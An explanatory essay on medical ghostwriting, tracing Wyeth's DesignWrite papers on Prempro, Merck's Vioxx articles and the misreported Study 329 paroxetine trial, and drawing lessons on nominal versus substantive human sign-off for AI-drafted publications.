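# Human Sign-off on AI-Written Publications: Lessons from Medical Ghostwriting

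## What a byline and a human sign-off are supposed to guarantee

In medical ghostwriting, a hidden writer, usually paid by a drug or chemical company, produces a scientific paper that academics sign as their own. Outsiders rarely see this. According to Langdon-Neuner's *Medical Ghost-Writing* (2008), the known cases surfaced when an employee spoke out, a court ordered a company to hand over documents, or an academic refused an invitation to sign. Language models have since made a similar arrangement cheap. Software drafts a research paper, a news story, a court filing or a letter to a patient, and a named person approves it. A sign-off is that person's approval, given before the text is published, filed or sent.

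In *IARC Planning*, a 2015 email to colleagues at the chemical company Monsanto, William Heydens proposed that company staff write parts of a planned paper and that outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review of its weedkiller glyphosate the same way. The journal retracted that review in 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025). A manager who approves an AI-drafted report without opening it may not intend to deceive anyone or be hiding a company's authorship, but people who later rely on the report will see the manager's name and assume the manager read it.

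### The two jobs of a byline

A byline gives credit. It also shows readers who vouches for the work and will answer for it if it turns out to be wrong.

*Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' guidance for medical journals, opens by stating that authorship brings credit, with academic, social and financial consequences, as well as responsibility and accountability for the published work. The Council of Science Editors' *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* gives accountability and transparency as the ultimate reason to identify authors and contributors.

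Readers rely on that second job even if they never think about it. Many medical journals make authors sign a form confirming that they did enough of the work to count as authors. In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) imagine an article that opens with a notice that the lead author has refused to sign this form and wishes to clarify what an industry-paid writer contributed. Readers would trust the article much less, even though its findings would be the same. So the names on a paper are a kind of evidence about it, separate from the text.

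Credit and accountability can go to different people, or accountability can go to nobody. An academic gains a publication by signing, and the company gains a respected name. A professional writer gains little from a byline because, as Langdon-Neuner points out, authorship does not advance a writer's career as it does an academic's. All three can be content with an arrangement that hides the person who knows the text best and names someone who hardly knows it. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked an anonymous ghostwriter about having a bad conscience, the ghostwriter replied that "if doctors have their name on it, that's their responsibility, not mine". That is a fair reading of what a byline means, but the byline protects readers only if the doctors also accept that responsibility.

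The split is cleaner with AI. ICMJE bars chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity and originality of a work, and it holds humans responsible for any submitted material that AI helped produce. A chatbot has no career or reputation at stake, so the second job falls entirely on the person who signs.

### Ghosts, guests and sponsors

In medicine, a ghostwriter, or ghost author, is someone who wrote or substantially shaped a publication but is not named anywhere in it. The everyday meaning is broader and includes people who are open about the job, as many political speechwriters are. The medical definition covers more than writing because a paper's conclusions may depend more on its statistician than on whoever wrote the text. Langdon-Neuner describes a study that compared the protocols of 44 clinical trials with the resulting papers. In 33 of the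 trials, someone who had written the protocol, run the statistics or drafted the manuscript was missing from both the byline and the acknowledgements.

A guest author, by contrast, is named on the byline but did too little of the work to deserve it. Guest authors are often chosen for their reputation. Stern and Lemmens write that drug companies use academics' names because readers presume that academics are independent. A company that pays for a study or paper and gains from its message is called the sponsor.

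Ghost and guest authorship often occur together, but not always. A department head who claims authorship of every paper from the department is a guest, even if everyone who did the work is also on the byline. A professional writer can also do a ghost's job legitimately, as an acknowledged medical writer whose help and funding the authors disclose in the paper. Langdon-Neuner, who edited the journal of the European Medical Writers Association and so had a stake in the matter, argues that companies mostly hire such writers for speed and efficiency, since large trials produce more material than busy researchers can write up.

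An invented example shows why these roles matter. A company tests a blood-pressure tablet on 800 patients, and a freelance writer turns the results into a 4,000-word paper under the name of a cardiologist, Dr Hale. The paper reports that the tablet works and that patients tolerated it well. It is honest if Hale designed the trial, holds the full data at the university, ran the analysis, told the writer what it showed and reworked two drafts, and if, in the acknowledgements, Hale thanks the writer and names the company that paid.

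If a paper omits the acknowledgement but nothing else changes, the writer becomes a ghostwriter. Readers aren't told something they had a right to know, but a competent person still vouches for the findings. Stern and Lemmens regard this as the milder case. They see less danger of bias when a research group keeps control of the data and the final analysis, and the remedy is simply to report what the writer did.

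Suppose instead that the company keeps the data. Nine patients fainted, but company staff recorded them as having withdrawn. The writer works from the company's tables, and Hale receives a finished manuscript by email, changes an adjective and signs. All 4,000 words match those of the honest paper, so a reader cannot tell the two apart. Hale could not have discovered the fainting by reading the manuscript, however carefully, because nothing Hale received mentions it. Even if nobody had fainted, Hale's signature would guarantee no more, since Hale would be right only by luck. If Hale adds a line thanking the writer and naming the company, the paper is no longer ghostwritten, but it still does not report that nine patients fainted.

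### Who wrote it, who was told, and who checked

People arguing about ghostwriting, and now about AI text, tend to conflate three questions that need separate answers: who wrote the text, whether the authors disclosed this, and whether anyone competent checked it.

All three can fail at once. Court proceedings revealed a list of 85 articles about the antidepressant sertraline from an agency that worked for its maker, Pfizer. Some were complete except for the author, listed as "TBD" (to be determined). By Langdon-Neuner's account, the agency's own writers produced 55 of the articles, and the named authors of the other 30 would not have had access to the raw data. All 85 reported positive results, and only two declared writing help. Of 41 other articles on the drug that researchers found in medical databases, 18 were positive, 20 negative and 3 ambiguous. The comparison cannot prove that hidden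 authorship distorted the findings, because a company may simply choose to write up its favourable results. But a reader who took the 85 bylines at face value would have thought that dozens of independent experts agreed.

Disclosure is the easiest of the three to demand, but it is a weaker protection than it looks. Langdon-Neuner gives the example of a review article whose authors thanked Sally Laden for "editorial support in developing early drafts" and separately reported an unrestricted grant from the company Cyberonics. The news section of *Science* criticised the wording because the authors never stated outright that Cyberonics had paid Laden. Better wording would have fixed that, but it would not have shown whether the authors had seen the raw data, which Langdon-Neuner treats as a separate problem.

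AI drafting can create the same gap. Anwar, a research consultant, argued in the guest post *The Ghost in the Machine* (2026) that a researcher who submits a largely AI-drafted article without saying so is engaging in a new form of ghost authorship, with the human as "merely the final editor and submitter". Anwar would allow AI to draft whole sections on two conditions, full disclosure and human verification. Authors who cannot defend a section's core claims or trace its sources would have to rewrite it or substantiate it in full. An author can meet one condition without the other, for example by disclosing that an AI model drafted the introduction but never opening the cited papers, or by checking every citation but not disclosing the model's use.

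The comparison with ghostwriting is imperfect. Readers want to know about a drug company's writer mainly so that they can discount for the company's interest, and a language model usually has no such sponsor. Its typical fault is a confident error, and knowing that a model wrote a sentence does little to help a reader spot one. For AI text, then, it probably matters more whether somebody checked it than whether a model wrote it. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, argues that "transparency without accountability is publication without consequence" and criticizes the field for treating the two as interchangeable.

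### Nominal oversight and substantive review

"A human reviewed it" can describe very different events. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that writers on AI regularly invoke human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule. In nominal oversight, or rubber-stamping, someone approves a text without examining its substance. In substantive review, the content is examined by someone who can find its errors and is free to change or reject it.

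Reviewers can review a text substantively only if they have the knowledge to recognise an error, access to the evidence behind the text, time to check the text against that evidence, and the power to change or reject the text.

Recent work on oversight gives much the same list. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer has no practical capacity for independent judgement, and says the reviewer may lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives. *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has separate headings for expertise, interpretable decisions, realistic timeframes and authority. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*,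 from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), sets out a legal test. Under this test, an organisation cannot escape EU limits on fully automated decisions by "fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, consider all the relevant data, and provide more than a "token gesture".

These works mostly concern decisions about people, such as who gets a benefit or a loan. The conditions also apply to texts, but the reviewer needs more time. A loan recommendation is a single output to accept or refuse, while a 4,000-word paper may contain a couple of hundred claims, any of which could be false.

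In real cases, reviewers have lacked one or more of the conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups, and advisers had formal authority to override it. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advisers had too many cases and too little training, and the algorithm's outputs were presented in a form that was hard to judge. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In England in 2020, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to adjust school grades. It had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

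Power is also the condition that signers most easily overestimate. Langdon-Neuner recounts how a drug company sent the psychiatrist David Healy a finished review article to publish under his name. Healy found its claims for the drug exaggerated and sent back a different version. The company replied that his version lacked some important commercial points, and its own version later appeared in a journal under another scientist's name. Healy knew enough to see the problem and was free to withhold his signature, but he had no power over the company's text.

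Someone can meet all four conditions and still sign a paper without reading it. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) address this in their own list, which requires causal power over the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and "fitting intentions", meaning that the overseer actually wants to reduce the risk. The last condition was missing in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019. The EDPS reports that staff in theory had the power and understanding to override the notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without a proper review. A guest author has a similar incentive to skip the review, because signing is enough to get the publication and careful reading only delays it.

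Sterz and colleagues also connect oversight to blame. They define a person as morally responsible for an outcome only if the person had the power to affect it, enough knowledge of the situation and control over their own actions. By that definition, Hale is responsible for signing the invented paper but not for the nine missing patients, whom Hale had no means of knowing about. Readers who rely on the byline will take questions about those patients to Hale, who cannot answer them.

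AI also introduces the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong. This can make a review fail even when the reviewer has the necessary knowledge, evidence, time and power. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, and experienced radiologists were also affected. Reliable systems make the problem worse because, as Sterz and colleagues explain, it is rational to turn your attention elsewhere when a machine keeps being right, and carelessness becomes a habit if nothing bad happens for a while.

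This habit is hard to see from the outside. If a reviewer approves 98 of 100 drafts without a change, the drafts may have been good or the reviewer may have stopped reading. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against treating the two as the same, and recommend that organisations test whether reviewers have the power to review instead of counting completed reviews.

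## Prempro: how a marketing firm wrote papers for academics to sign

Prempro is a pill for hot flushes and other symptoms of menopause that combines an oestrogen with a second hormone, a progestin. The American drug company Wyeth launched it in the mid-1990s, when it already sold Premarin, an oestrogen pill dating from 1942. Doctors came to prescribe hormone therapy for much more than hot flushes. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, recounts that promoters in the 1990s credited it with preventing heart disease, osteoporosis, Alzheimer's disease and even tooth loss. But in 1998 a large randomised trial found no heart benefit in women who already had heart disease. A second large randomised trial, the Women's Health Initiative, stopped its test of combined therapy in July 2002 because women taking the hormones had more breast cancer, heart disease and stroke, though they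 also had fewer fractures.

Thousands of women with breast cancer sued Wyeth, and their lawyers found the company's correspondence with DesignWrite, a medical communications firm in Princeton, New Jersey. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* asked the court to unseal it. In July 2009 a federal judge in Arkansas released about 1,500 documents, which PLOS, the journal's publisher, posted as the *Wyeth Ghostwriting Archive*. Fugh-Berman, of Georgetown University, published the first academic analysis of them a year later. She had first read them as a paid expert witness for the women. Because the women's lawyers gathered the documents to win a case, they are hardly a fair sample of Wyeth's dealings with academics. But they are unusually good evidence of how ghostwritten papers are produced, because they include the schedules, price lists and emails of the people who did the work.

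### From marketing plan to manuscript

Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to plan publications, starting from what the company wanted doctors to believe. Slides for one planning team included the instructions "Identify data gaps" and "Fill the gap with review papers". A review article summarises existing studies and often recommends a treatment, so a company can commission one when it has no new results or when the new results are bad.

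At a meeting on 15 June 2000, someone proposed that John Eden, an Australian gynaecologist, sign a paper that would cast doubt on whether progestins cause breast cancer. The paper did not yet have an outline. US Senator Grassley, who was investigating the drug industry's influence on doctors, listed five Wyeth employees who attended (Grassley, 2008). A lawyer later asked one of them, Jeanne Marie Durocher, whether all the Wyeth staff present came from marketing, and she testified, "That is correct and unusual."

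DesignWrite had set out the rest of the process in a 1996 plan for Wyeth. Fugh-Berman's *Ghostwriting 101* (2009) reproduces the schedule for a typical paper, which starts when Wyeth hands over a data report:

| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| DesignWrite prepares an outline | 2 |
| Wyeth reviews it | 2 |
| DesignWrite writes the first draft | 4–8 |
| Wyeth reviews it | 2 |
| DesignWrite writes a second draft to meet Wyeth's comments | 2–3 |
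| The selected author reviews the second draft | 2 |
| DesignWrite adds the author's comments | 2 |
| DesignWrite helps to submit the paper to a journal | 2 |
| DesignWrite answers the journal's peer reviewers and resubmits | 2 |

Preparing a paper for submission takes 18 to 23 weeks. Wyeth has four of those weeks for its two reviews. The person who will sign the paper has two weeks, after the company has had its changes made.

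In a March 1999 email to Wyeth's marketing department, DesignWrite's Rosie Lynch described much the same sequence of steps. The firm would choose a journal, write the manuscript, and then "recruit a suitable well-recognized expert to lend his/her name as author". Once the expert had approved the content, Wyeth would review the manuscript again and release it. If the journal rejected the paper, DesignWrite would restyle it for another within ten working days.

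Some academics received an outline and could comment before anyone wrote a draft, while others joined much later. Wilson's *Drug Maker Said to Pay Ghostwriters for Journal Articles* (2008), in *The New York Times*, reports that a Wyeth tracking report listed ten manuscripts that the company had finished before sending them to the supposed author. In a November 2003 email, a DesignWrite writer thanked colleagues for approving a set of manuscripts on Totelle, another Wyeth hormone product, and added that one could not move forward because nobody had told the writer who its authors were. The *PLoS Medicine* editors quoted that email in *Ghostwriting* (2009) when they called on journals to retract every paper with proven ghostwriting.

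DesignWrite also responded to peer reviewers. One reviewer wanted to change a passage on the "absence of a definitive causal relationship" between oestrogen and breast cancer. DesignWrite's writer replied that the change was "not justified". The journal's editor would have had good reason to think this was the academic's own scientific judgement.

On the 1996 price list, a review article was $20,000 and a report of a clinical trial was $16,000. The price of a review later rose to $25,000. Wyeth also paid $25,000 for each of four papers on its trials of low-dose Prempro. By 2003 DesignWrite had a separate price of $10,000 for editing a manuscript that an author or another agency had written. Although the firm distinguished editing from writing in its prices, the published papers commonly thanked its staff for "editorial assistance". Fugh-Berman found no evidence that the named authors received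 any money for signing.

DesignWrite credited itself with more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on the Premarin family of drugs between 1997 and 2003, plus more than 50 abstracts and posters, but that total may include papers that academics largely wrote themselves. In *Medical Papers by Ghostwriters Pushed Therapy*, a *New York Times* report on the documents, Singer (2009) counted 26 papers in which ghostwriters had played a major role, published in 18 journals between 1998 and 2005.

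### One paper from outline to print

In 2003 a DesignWrite employee wrote a 14-page outline for a review of treatments for hot flushes and night sweats. The author was listed as "TBD", as on the sertraline list. In July the firm sent the outline to Gloria Bachmann, a professor of obstetrics and gynaecology in New Jersey with 30 years of experience in menopause. She called it "excellent as written".

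Bachmann asked for a different title, according to emails quoted in the Center for Health Journalism's *Doctors Behaving Badly* (2009). She wanted one that mentioned "evidence based treatment options" or otherwise drew attention to the "data driven writing style". When she received the first draft in September, she replied that it was "an A plus article" overall. She said she had reviewed the whole article, had marked one correction in red and saw no need for further drafts.

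*The Journal of Reproductive Medicine* published the paper in March 2005, almost word for word as DesignWrite had drafted it, with Bachmann as the lead author. It called hormones the "gold standard" for hot flushes and was less favorable about the alternatives. Bachmann's most visible contribution was the phrase "Evidence-Based Treatment Options" in the title, which made a commissioned article look more neutral. The acknowledgements thanked several writers but did not name their employer, DesignWrite, which had charged Wyeth $25,000 for the paper. The first page carried a note stating that the author had no connection to any company or product mentioned in the article.

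Bachmann told Singer that the emails don't show her contributions by phone and in meetings. She said she had agreed to review the draft and make sure it was accurate, and that "this is my work, this is what I believe". She may well have done what she described. The paper discussed published studies that a specialist could look up, and the emails don't rule out that she did. She made only one correction, which she could have done after either a careful reading or a quick one. But even if she checked every reference, readers did not know that the maker of the "gold standard" had commissioned the comparison.

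### How much the named authors changed

Other academics did more. Sandra Leiblum, whom DesignWrite recruited for a paper on menopause and sexuality, was puzzled by the arrangement and asked whether she would be "more of an 'editor' rather than the major writer". She then complained of "many factual errors" and of too much emphasis on hormones compared with relationships, and withheld her agreement until DesignWrite had made the numerous changes she wanted. The paper that she and Bachmann published in 2004 nevertheless linked the loss of oestrogen to lower self-esteem and diminished sexual desire, in line with Wyeth's 2003 plan to stress the benefits of hormones for quality of life and sexual health.

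The cardiologist Kwang Kon Koh also had some influence on his paper, whose history Klausner traces through the archive in *DIDA*. In August 2000 DesignWrite hired a freelance writer, Stephen Gutkin, to write about hormones and the lining of blood vessels. The firm paid him for the outline before Koh had confirmed that he would be the author. In October an editor at the firm told Gutkin to cut anything that "doesn't bolster the main message", but said Koh's own additions would "probably have to stay", whatever they were. The following April Koh proposed Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, as a co-author. The paper, published in 2003, thanked Mittleman for editorial assistance and did not mention Gutkin. Koh had tried to make the byline more accurate, apparently without knowing who had written the draft.

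Wyeth and DesignWrite tolerated edits that didn't change the message. When one author wanted to shorten a paper on bone loss for a practical audience, participants at a 2002 planning meeting agreed, provided the paper still presented hormones as the most cost-effective way to prevent it. When another author sent a manuscript to a journal without asking, DesignWrite gave him an updated draft and tried to get its revisions back into the paper.

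In other cases the participants disagree about who wrote what. Barbara Sherwin, a psychologist at McGill University, was the sole named author of a 2000 paper on mild cognitive impairment. According to PLOS, DesignWrite had faxed her the article for review 18 months before it appeared. Maclean's, in *The murky world of academic ghostwriting*, reports that Sherwin offered to credit Mittleman, who, by Sherwin's account, declined, saying "You did all the work". Mittleman had testified in 2006 that a DesignWrite writer wrote the paper. Sherwin received a reprimand for not acknowledging the editorial help.

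### Who had the final say

Wyeth defended itself by saying that the academics controlled the papers. In 2008 its spokesman Michael Lampe said that the unpaid authors had exercised "substantive editorial control" and had the final say over the content, according to KFF Health News' *Sen. Grassley Sends Letters to Wyeth, Medical Communications Firm*. DesignWrite's president, Michael Platt, claimed that they had "complete editorial control" in a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Wyeth Paid for Articles Promoting Use of Company's Hormone-Replacement Drugs*. Yet according to Wyeth's own tracking report, the company had to give final approval to any revisions to the ten finished manuscripts.

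Both accounts contain some truth. Leiblum could keep her name off a paper by refusing to sign it, but the draft would still exist. In a 1999 email about reusing old papers, Gerald Burr of Wyeth advised colleagues to give new authors the ghostwriter's draft as it stood before the first author changed it, explaining that "Wyeth owns Karen's draft, not the final publication". An academic's corrections would therefore improve only the paper she or he signed, and the next signatory would receive the uncorrected text.

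Eden's case is the most disputed. After the June 2000 meeting, Wyeth's marketing manager Mark Barbee wrote to him proposing a review article. In the letter, printed in Center for Health Journalism's *Dr. Archer's Ghost* (2009), Barbee explained that DesignWrite worked with the Premarin marketing team and that "Wyeth cannot pay you for this endeavor" but could supply a writer. According to Grassley, Caron Pruiett completed the first draft. *Archives of Internal Medicine* rejected the paper. *The American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* published it as an editors' choice in May 2003, ten months after the Women's Health Initiative had tied the drug to breast cancer. It included the statement that there was "no definitive evidence" that progestins cause the disease.

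Eden denies that anyone ghostwrote the paper and has said he had no idea Wyeth was guiding it, according to Center for Health Journalism's *Researcher who regretted ghost-written HRT review has more regrets*. The journal investigated and cleared him, according to PharmAsia News' *Journal Finds Aussie Breast-Cancer Study Not Influenced By Drug Firm*. Barbee's letter makes it hard to accept that Eden knew nothing of the marketing team's interest, though it did not reveal that people at a meeting had already decided what the paper would question. Eden's own research had suggested that high doses of progestin helped women with breast cancer. Wyeth had picked someone who already leaned toward its position, so it did not need to change his mind. That would explain why so many signatories could sincerely say that the papers reflected their views.

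Other authors saw nothing wrong with what they had done. Wyeth recruited Lila Nachtigall for a 1999 paper after DesignWrite had drafted it. She told Wilson that she had written all of her roughly 1,000 articles and did not remember Wyeth giving her an outline. David Archer, who put his name to several papers, told the Center for Health Journalism that nobody had paid him for them. He said he took part in some because he thought the information was worth sharing, and in others because doing so let him see results he might not otherwise have seen.

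### The messages the papers carried

Fugh-Berman compared planned messages with the published sentences. The papers cast doubt on the link between hormones and breast cancer, defended heart benefits that the trials had not found, recommended hormones for unapproved uses and disparaged competing products. US law forbids companies to promote drugs for unapproved uses, but it does not count journal articles as promotion. DesignWrite's papers could therefore discuss hormones as protection against Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, blindness and wrinkles. A 2002 paper stated that there was no evidence that oestrogen helped to treat Alzheimer's disease, and gave this as a reason to start hormones "as early as possible after menopause". Later analyses of the Women's Health Initiative found that hormone therapy raised the risk of dementia.

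Two papers that the physician M. G. Curtis signed show how closely the text could follow Wyeth's interests. Wyeth had planned negative messages about raloxifene, a rival osteoporosis drug of a type called SERMs, and a 1999 paper under Curtis's name warned that the risks and benefits of SERMs needed better study. But Wyeth was developing its own SERM, and DesignWrite decided to suggest that future ones might be better. In 2001 a second paper under Curtis's name reported that the next generation was "eagerly anticipated". Either sentence could pass a fact-check, but the bias lies in the choice of what to write about and when, which a reader of one finished manuscript is unlikely to notice.

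Some published messages can be traced to a marketer's comment. In April 2001 Wyeth and DesignWrite held a forum on breast cancer in Philadelphia, having chosen the speakers and their topics. DesignWrite turned the speakers' slides into articles for a journal supplement, with a handout for patients. Durocher, from Wyeth's marketing department, suggested adding to the handout that women on hormones who develop cancer have a "less virulent" kind. The printed handout stated that such women tend to have smaller, less aggressive tumours, an implication that Fugh-Berman calls false. The supplement credited an unrestricted Wyeth grant and attributed all opinions to the authors, but did not mention DesignWrite.

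Marketers also tried to influence trial reports. In 2003 DesignWrite staff told a Wyeth physician that they would prefer the main paper on a new hormone combination to leave out the metabolic data, which "would cause labeling problems" and make the paper useless for promotion. An academic who received only the finished manuscript would have been in Dr Hale's position. The same problem arises in Study 329, a trial of an antidepressant.

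### Did the papers change prescribing?

Fugh-Berman concludes that marketing messages in journals "almost certainly contributed" to the use of hormones by millions of women with no medical need for them. Wyeth paid $413,140.60 for the Philadelphia meeting, the supplement and the supplement's accreditation as continuing education for doctors. The supplement went to 128,000 physicians, and Wyeth bought another 1,500 copies for its sales force. Wilson puts US prescriptions for hormone therapy at more than 126 million in 2001, with sales of $3 billion.

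It is unknown how much the ghostwritten papers influenced doctors. Nobody appears to have compared doctors who read them with doctors who did not, and such a study would be difficult because the same doctors also met sales representatives, attended sponsored talks and read independent research. Hormone therapy had been popular since the 1980s, long before DesignWrite's first paper on it. Observational studies had led many researchers to believe in its benefits without Wyeth's help.

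The papers' influence after 2002 is unclear. Wyeth's managers asked in spring 2002 for at least one positive study a month, but the papers could not keep prescribing from falling steeply once the Women's Health Initiative, a large trial, published its results that year. However, Fugh-Berman, McDonald and colleagues (2011), in *Promotional Tone in Reviews of Menopausal Hormone Therapy*, report that about half of US gynaecologists still distrusted the trial's results. Years of reassuring reviews may have contributed to that distrust, as may many doctors' experience of patients who felt better on hormones.

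Pfizer, which had bought Wyeth, responded to Fugh-Berman's analysis by pointing to her work for the plaintiffs. It added that she had not shown that the articles contained inaccuracies or that their authors had given up control, according to International Business Times' *Wyeth paid writers promote hormone therapy*. The point about accuracy is weaker than it sounds, because Fugh-Berman does dispute specific claims, such as the one about less aggressive cancers, and a review can mislead through its selection of studies even if it reports each one correctly. However, her conclusion about prescribing is still an inference from how widely the papers circulated and how much doctors rely on journals.

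### Merck's papers on Vioxx

Merck, the maker of the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), had a similar arrangement. The drug came off the market in 2004 over heart risks. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, JAMA, 2008) examines about 250 relevant documents from lawsuits against the company. One researcher read them all and the others reviewed a selection. The team also searched a medical database for the published articles. Like Fugh-Berman, its members had consulted for people suing the manufacturer.

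They describe two ways Merck produced papers. For clinical trials, Merck's own scientists often prepared the manuscript, alone or with a publishing company, and then recruited academics, who were frequently listed as first or second author. One draft listed its lead author as "External author?". For review articles, marketing staff planned the paper, hired a company to write it and found an academic to be listed as author, commonly the only one. Merck offered these academics a fee, but Wyeth said it did not.

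Ross and colleagues then checked 96 published articles for disclosures. Of 24 trial reports, 22 disclosed Merck's funding. Of 72 reviews, only 36 disclosed either that Merck had sponsored the article or that it had paid the author. These figures don't show how many of the 96 articles had ghostwriters, but they suggest that readers knew least about the reviews, where marketing staff had the most say. *More Controversy Surrounding Merck and Vioxx*, from Our Bodies Ourselves, reports that Merck denied any wrongdoing.

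### Why a small edit feels like authorship

Leiblum asked about her role in reply to an email in which Mittleman had written, "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" A postdoc is a junior researcher in a professor's group, and professors routinely sign papers that their postdocs drafted, so the comparison made the arrangement sound like ordinary academic life. But a postdoc works for the professor, usually on a question the professor helped choose, and is listed as an author, whereas DesignWrite's writers worked for Wyeth on Wyeth's question and were at most thanked at the end of the paper.

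Mittleman also promised Leiblum "complete editorial control", and Leiblum did have a good deal of control over the wording. This is probably why the process satisfied so many of the academics. A specialist who reads a competent draft, corrects a figure, improves the title and sees the changes accepted has done real work, and can easily feel that the paper is their own. Nothing in the experience draws attention to the decisions made earlier, such as which question to ask, which studies to leave out and which conclusion to reach. *Challenging Medical Ghostwriting in US Courts* (Bosch, Esfandiari and McHenry, 2012), an essay that proposes suing guest authors, argues that even a substantial contribution to the drafting means little if the marketing message was in the first draft.

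Most of these academics knew enough to review the papers, and the evidence for review articles was in any good medical library. But to use that knowledge or evidence, they would have had to set the draft aside and ask what they would have concluded without it, and two weeks with a polished manuscript gave them little reason to do so. Anthony Scialli, a Georgetown gynaecologist whom the Center for Health Journalism consulted about Archer's papers, said that if a company pays a professional to write an article and a doctor approves it, the writer should be the author and the acknowledgements should thank the doctor for reviewing it.

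## Study 329: the authors of a misreported antidepressant trial

A signatory needs the patients' records to check a report of a clinical trial, and the sponsor often controls those records. In July 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published a report of a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine, sold as Paxil in the United States, with 22 named authors. Two worked for the drug's maker, SmithKline Beecham, now GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), and the other 20 were academics and clinicians. They concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". In 2015 an outside team re-examined the company's records and concluded that the drug had been neither safe nor effective in the trial.

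### The planned outcomes and the results

Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, and a group of academic colleagues proposed Study 329 to SmithKline Beecham in 1992, as McHenry and Jureidini recount in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting* (2008). McHenry and Jureidini had read about 10,000 pages of company documents, along with depositions (sworn pretrial testimony) from a lawsuit over the drug. A law firm suing the company had paid them for that analysis, but not for the article.

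Between April 1994 and March 1997, 12 centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 adolescents aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. The trial excluded anyone with a definite plan for suicide. It randomly assigned 93 patients to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to a placebo for eight weeks. Neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know who was taking which.

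The protocol, the plan that investigators write before a trial starts, named two primary outcomes, the measures that would determine whether the trial succeeded. Both used the Hamilton scale, a depression rating on which lower scores are better. One was the average fall in score. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning that their score at least halved or fell to 8 or below. The planners also specified that a drug had to beat the placebo by 4 points for the difference to matter clinically.

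Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) followed that protocol in *Restoring Study 329*, their reanalysis in *The BMJ*. The team included Jureidini and David Healy, the psychiatrist who had once refused to sign a drug company's ready-made review. Healy had also been an expert witness for people suing GSK over paroxetine. The team's efficacy figures matched those in the company's own clinical report.

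| Result | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Suicidal or self-injuring patients, 2001 paper | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, company's clinical report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Paroxetine beat the placebo by 1.6 points on the Hamilton score instead of 4. If neither drug had any effect, chance would produce differences among the three groups at least as large as those the trial found about one time in five for the Hamilton score and about one in four for response. The drugs did no better on the secondary outcomes in the protocol.

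Keller and his co-authors based their favourable conclusion on four other measures, which were not in the protocol. The company's report had compared the groups on 28 measures in all. If a drug has no effect and the measures are independent, the chance that at least one of 28 will look significant at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95²⁸, or about 76%. Depression ratings overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the overlap also means that when one measure looks significant by chance, others tend to as well.

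Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) defend the extra measures in *Response from the authors of the original Study 329*. They say the academics, not the sponsor, chose the measures before anyone knew who had taken which drug. Specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well for young patients, which is a sensible reason to add measures. But the protocol required a formal amendment for any change, and Le Noury and colleagues found none. They also repeatedly asked GSK for the analysis plan in which the company said it had listed the measures, but never received it.

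Even if the authors' account is right, good results on secondary measures after both primary outcomes have failed are a reason to run another trial, not to call a drug effective. The company had already run two more, and *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025) reports that both had failed by early 2001. George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of young people who killed themselves while taking Paxil, wrote the complaint to force a retraction, so it puts the case against the paper as strongly as possible, but it also quotes a good deal of testimony.

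### A first draft from a synopsis

In 1998 SmithKline Beecham hired a medical communications firm, Scientific Therapeutics Information, to turn the clinical report into a journal article. The firm quoted $17,250 for up to six drafts. Only SmithKline Beecham would review the first draft. Keller would join at the second and two more people at the third. The full list of authors would first see the fourth draft, and only "for comment". In practice, some authors started revising earlier, and the manuscript went through at least 11 drafts.

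The writer was Sally Laden, who also worked on the Cyberonics review article. The clinical report was more than 1,400 pages long, so the company gave her a synopsis. Her first draft listed eight primary outcomes instead of two, and paroxetine had succeeded on four of the eight. When a lawyer asked about this, Laden first said it "may have been my interpretation of the data" and later said she did not know why she had written it. McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who was responsible for the change.

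The two company employees on the author list raised objections. Rosemary Oakes, a statistician, pointed out that calling all eight outcomes primary was misleading, and the label became "depression related". James McCafferty complained that the draft played down serious adverse events, and he wrote an extra paragraph about them. Shortly before publication, someone, apparently inside the company, changed his text so that paroxetine looked less dangerous. The two real primary outcomes returned only after the journal's peer reviewers had seen the manuscript.

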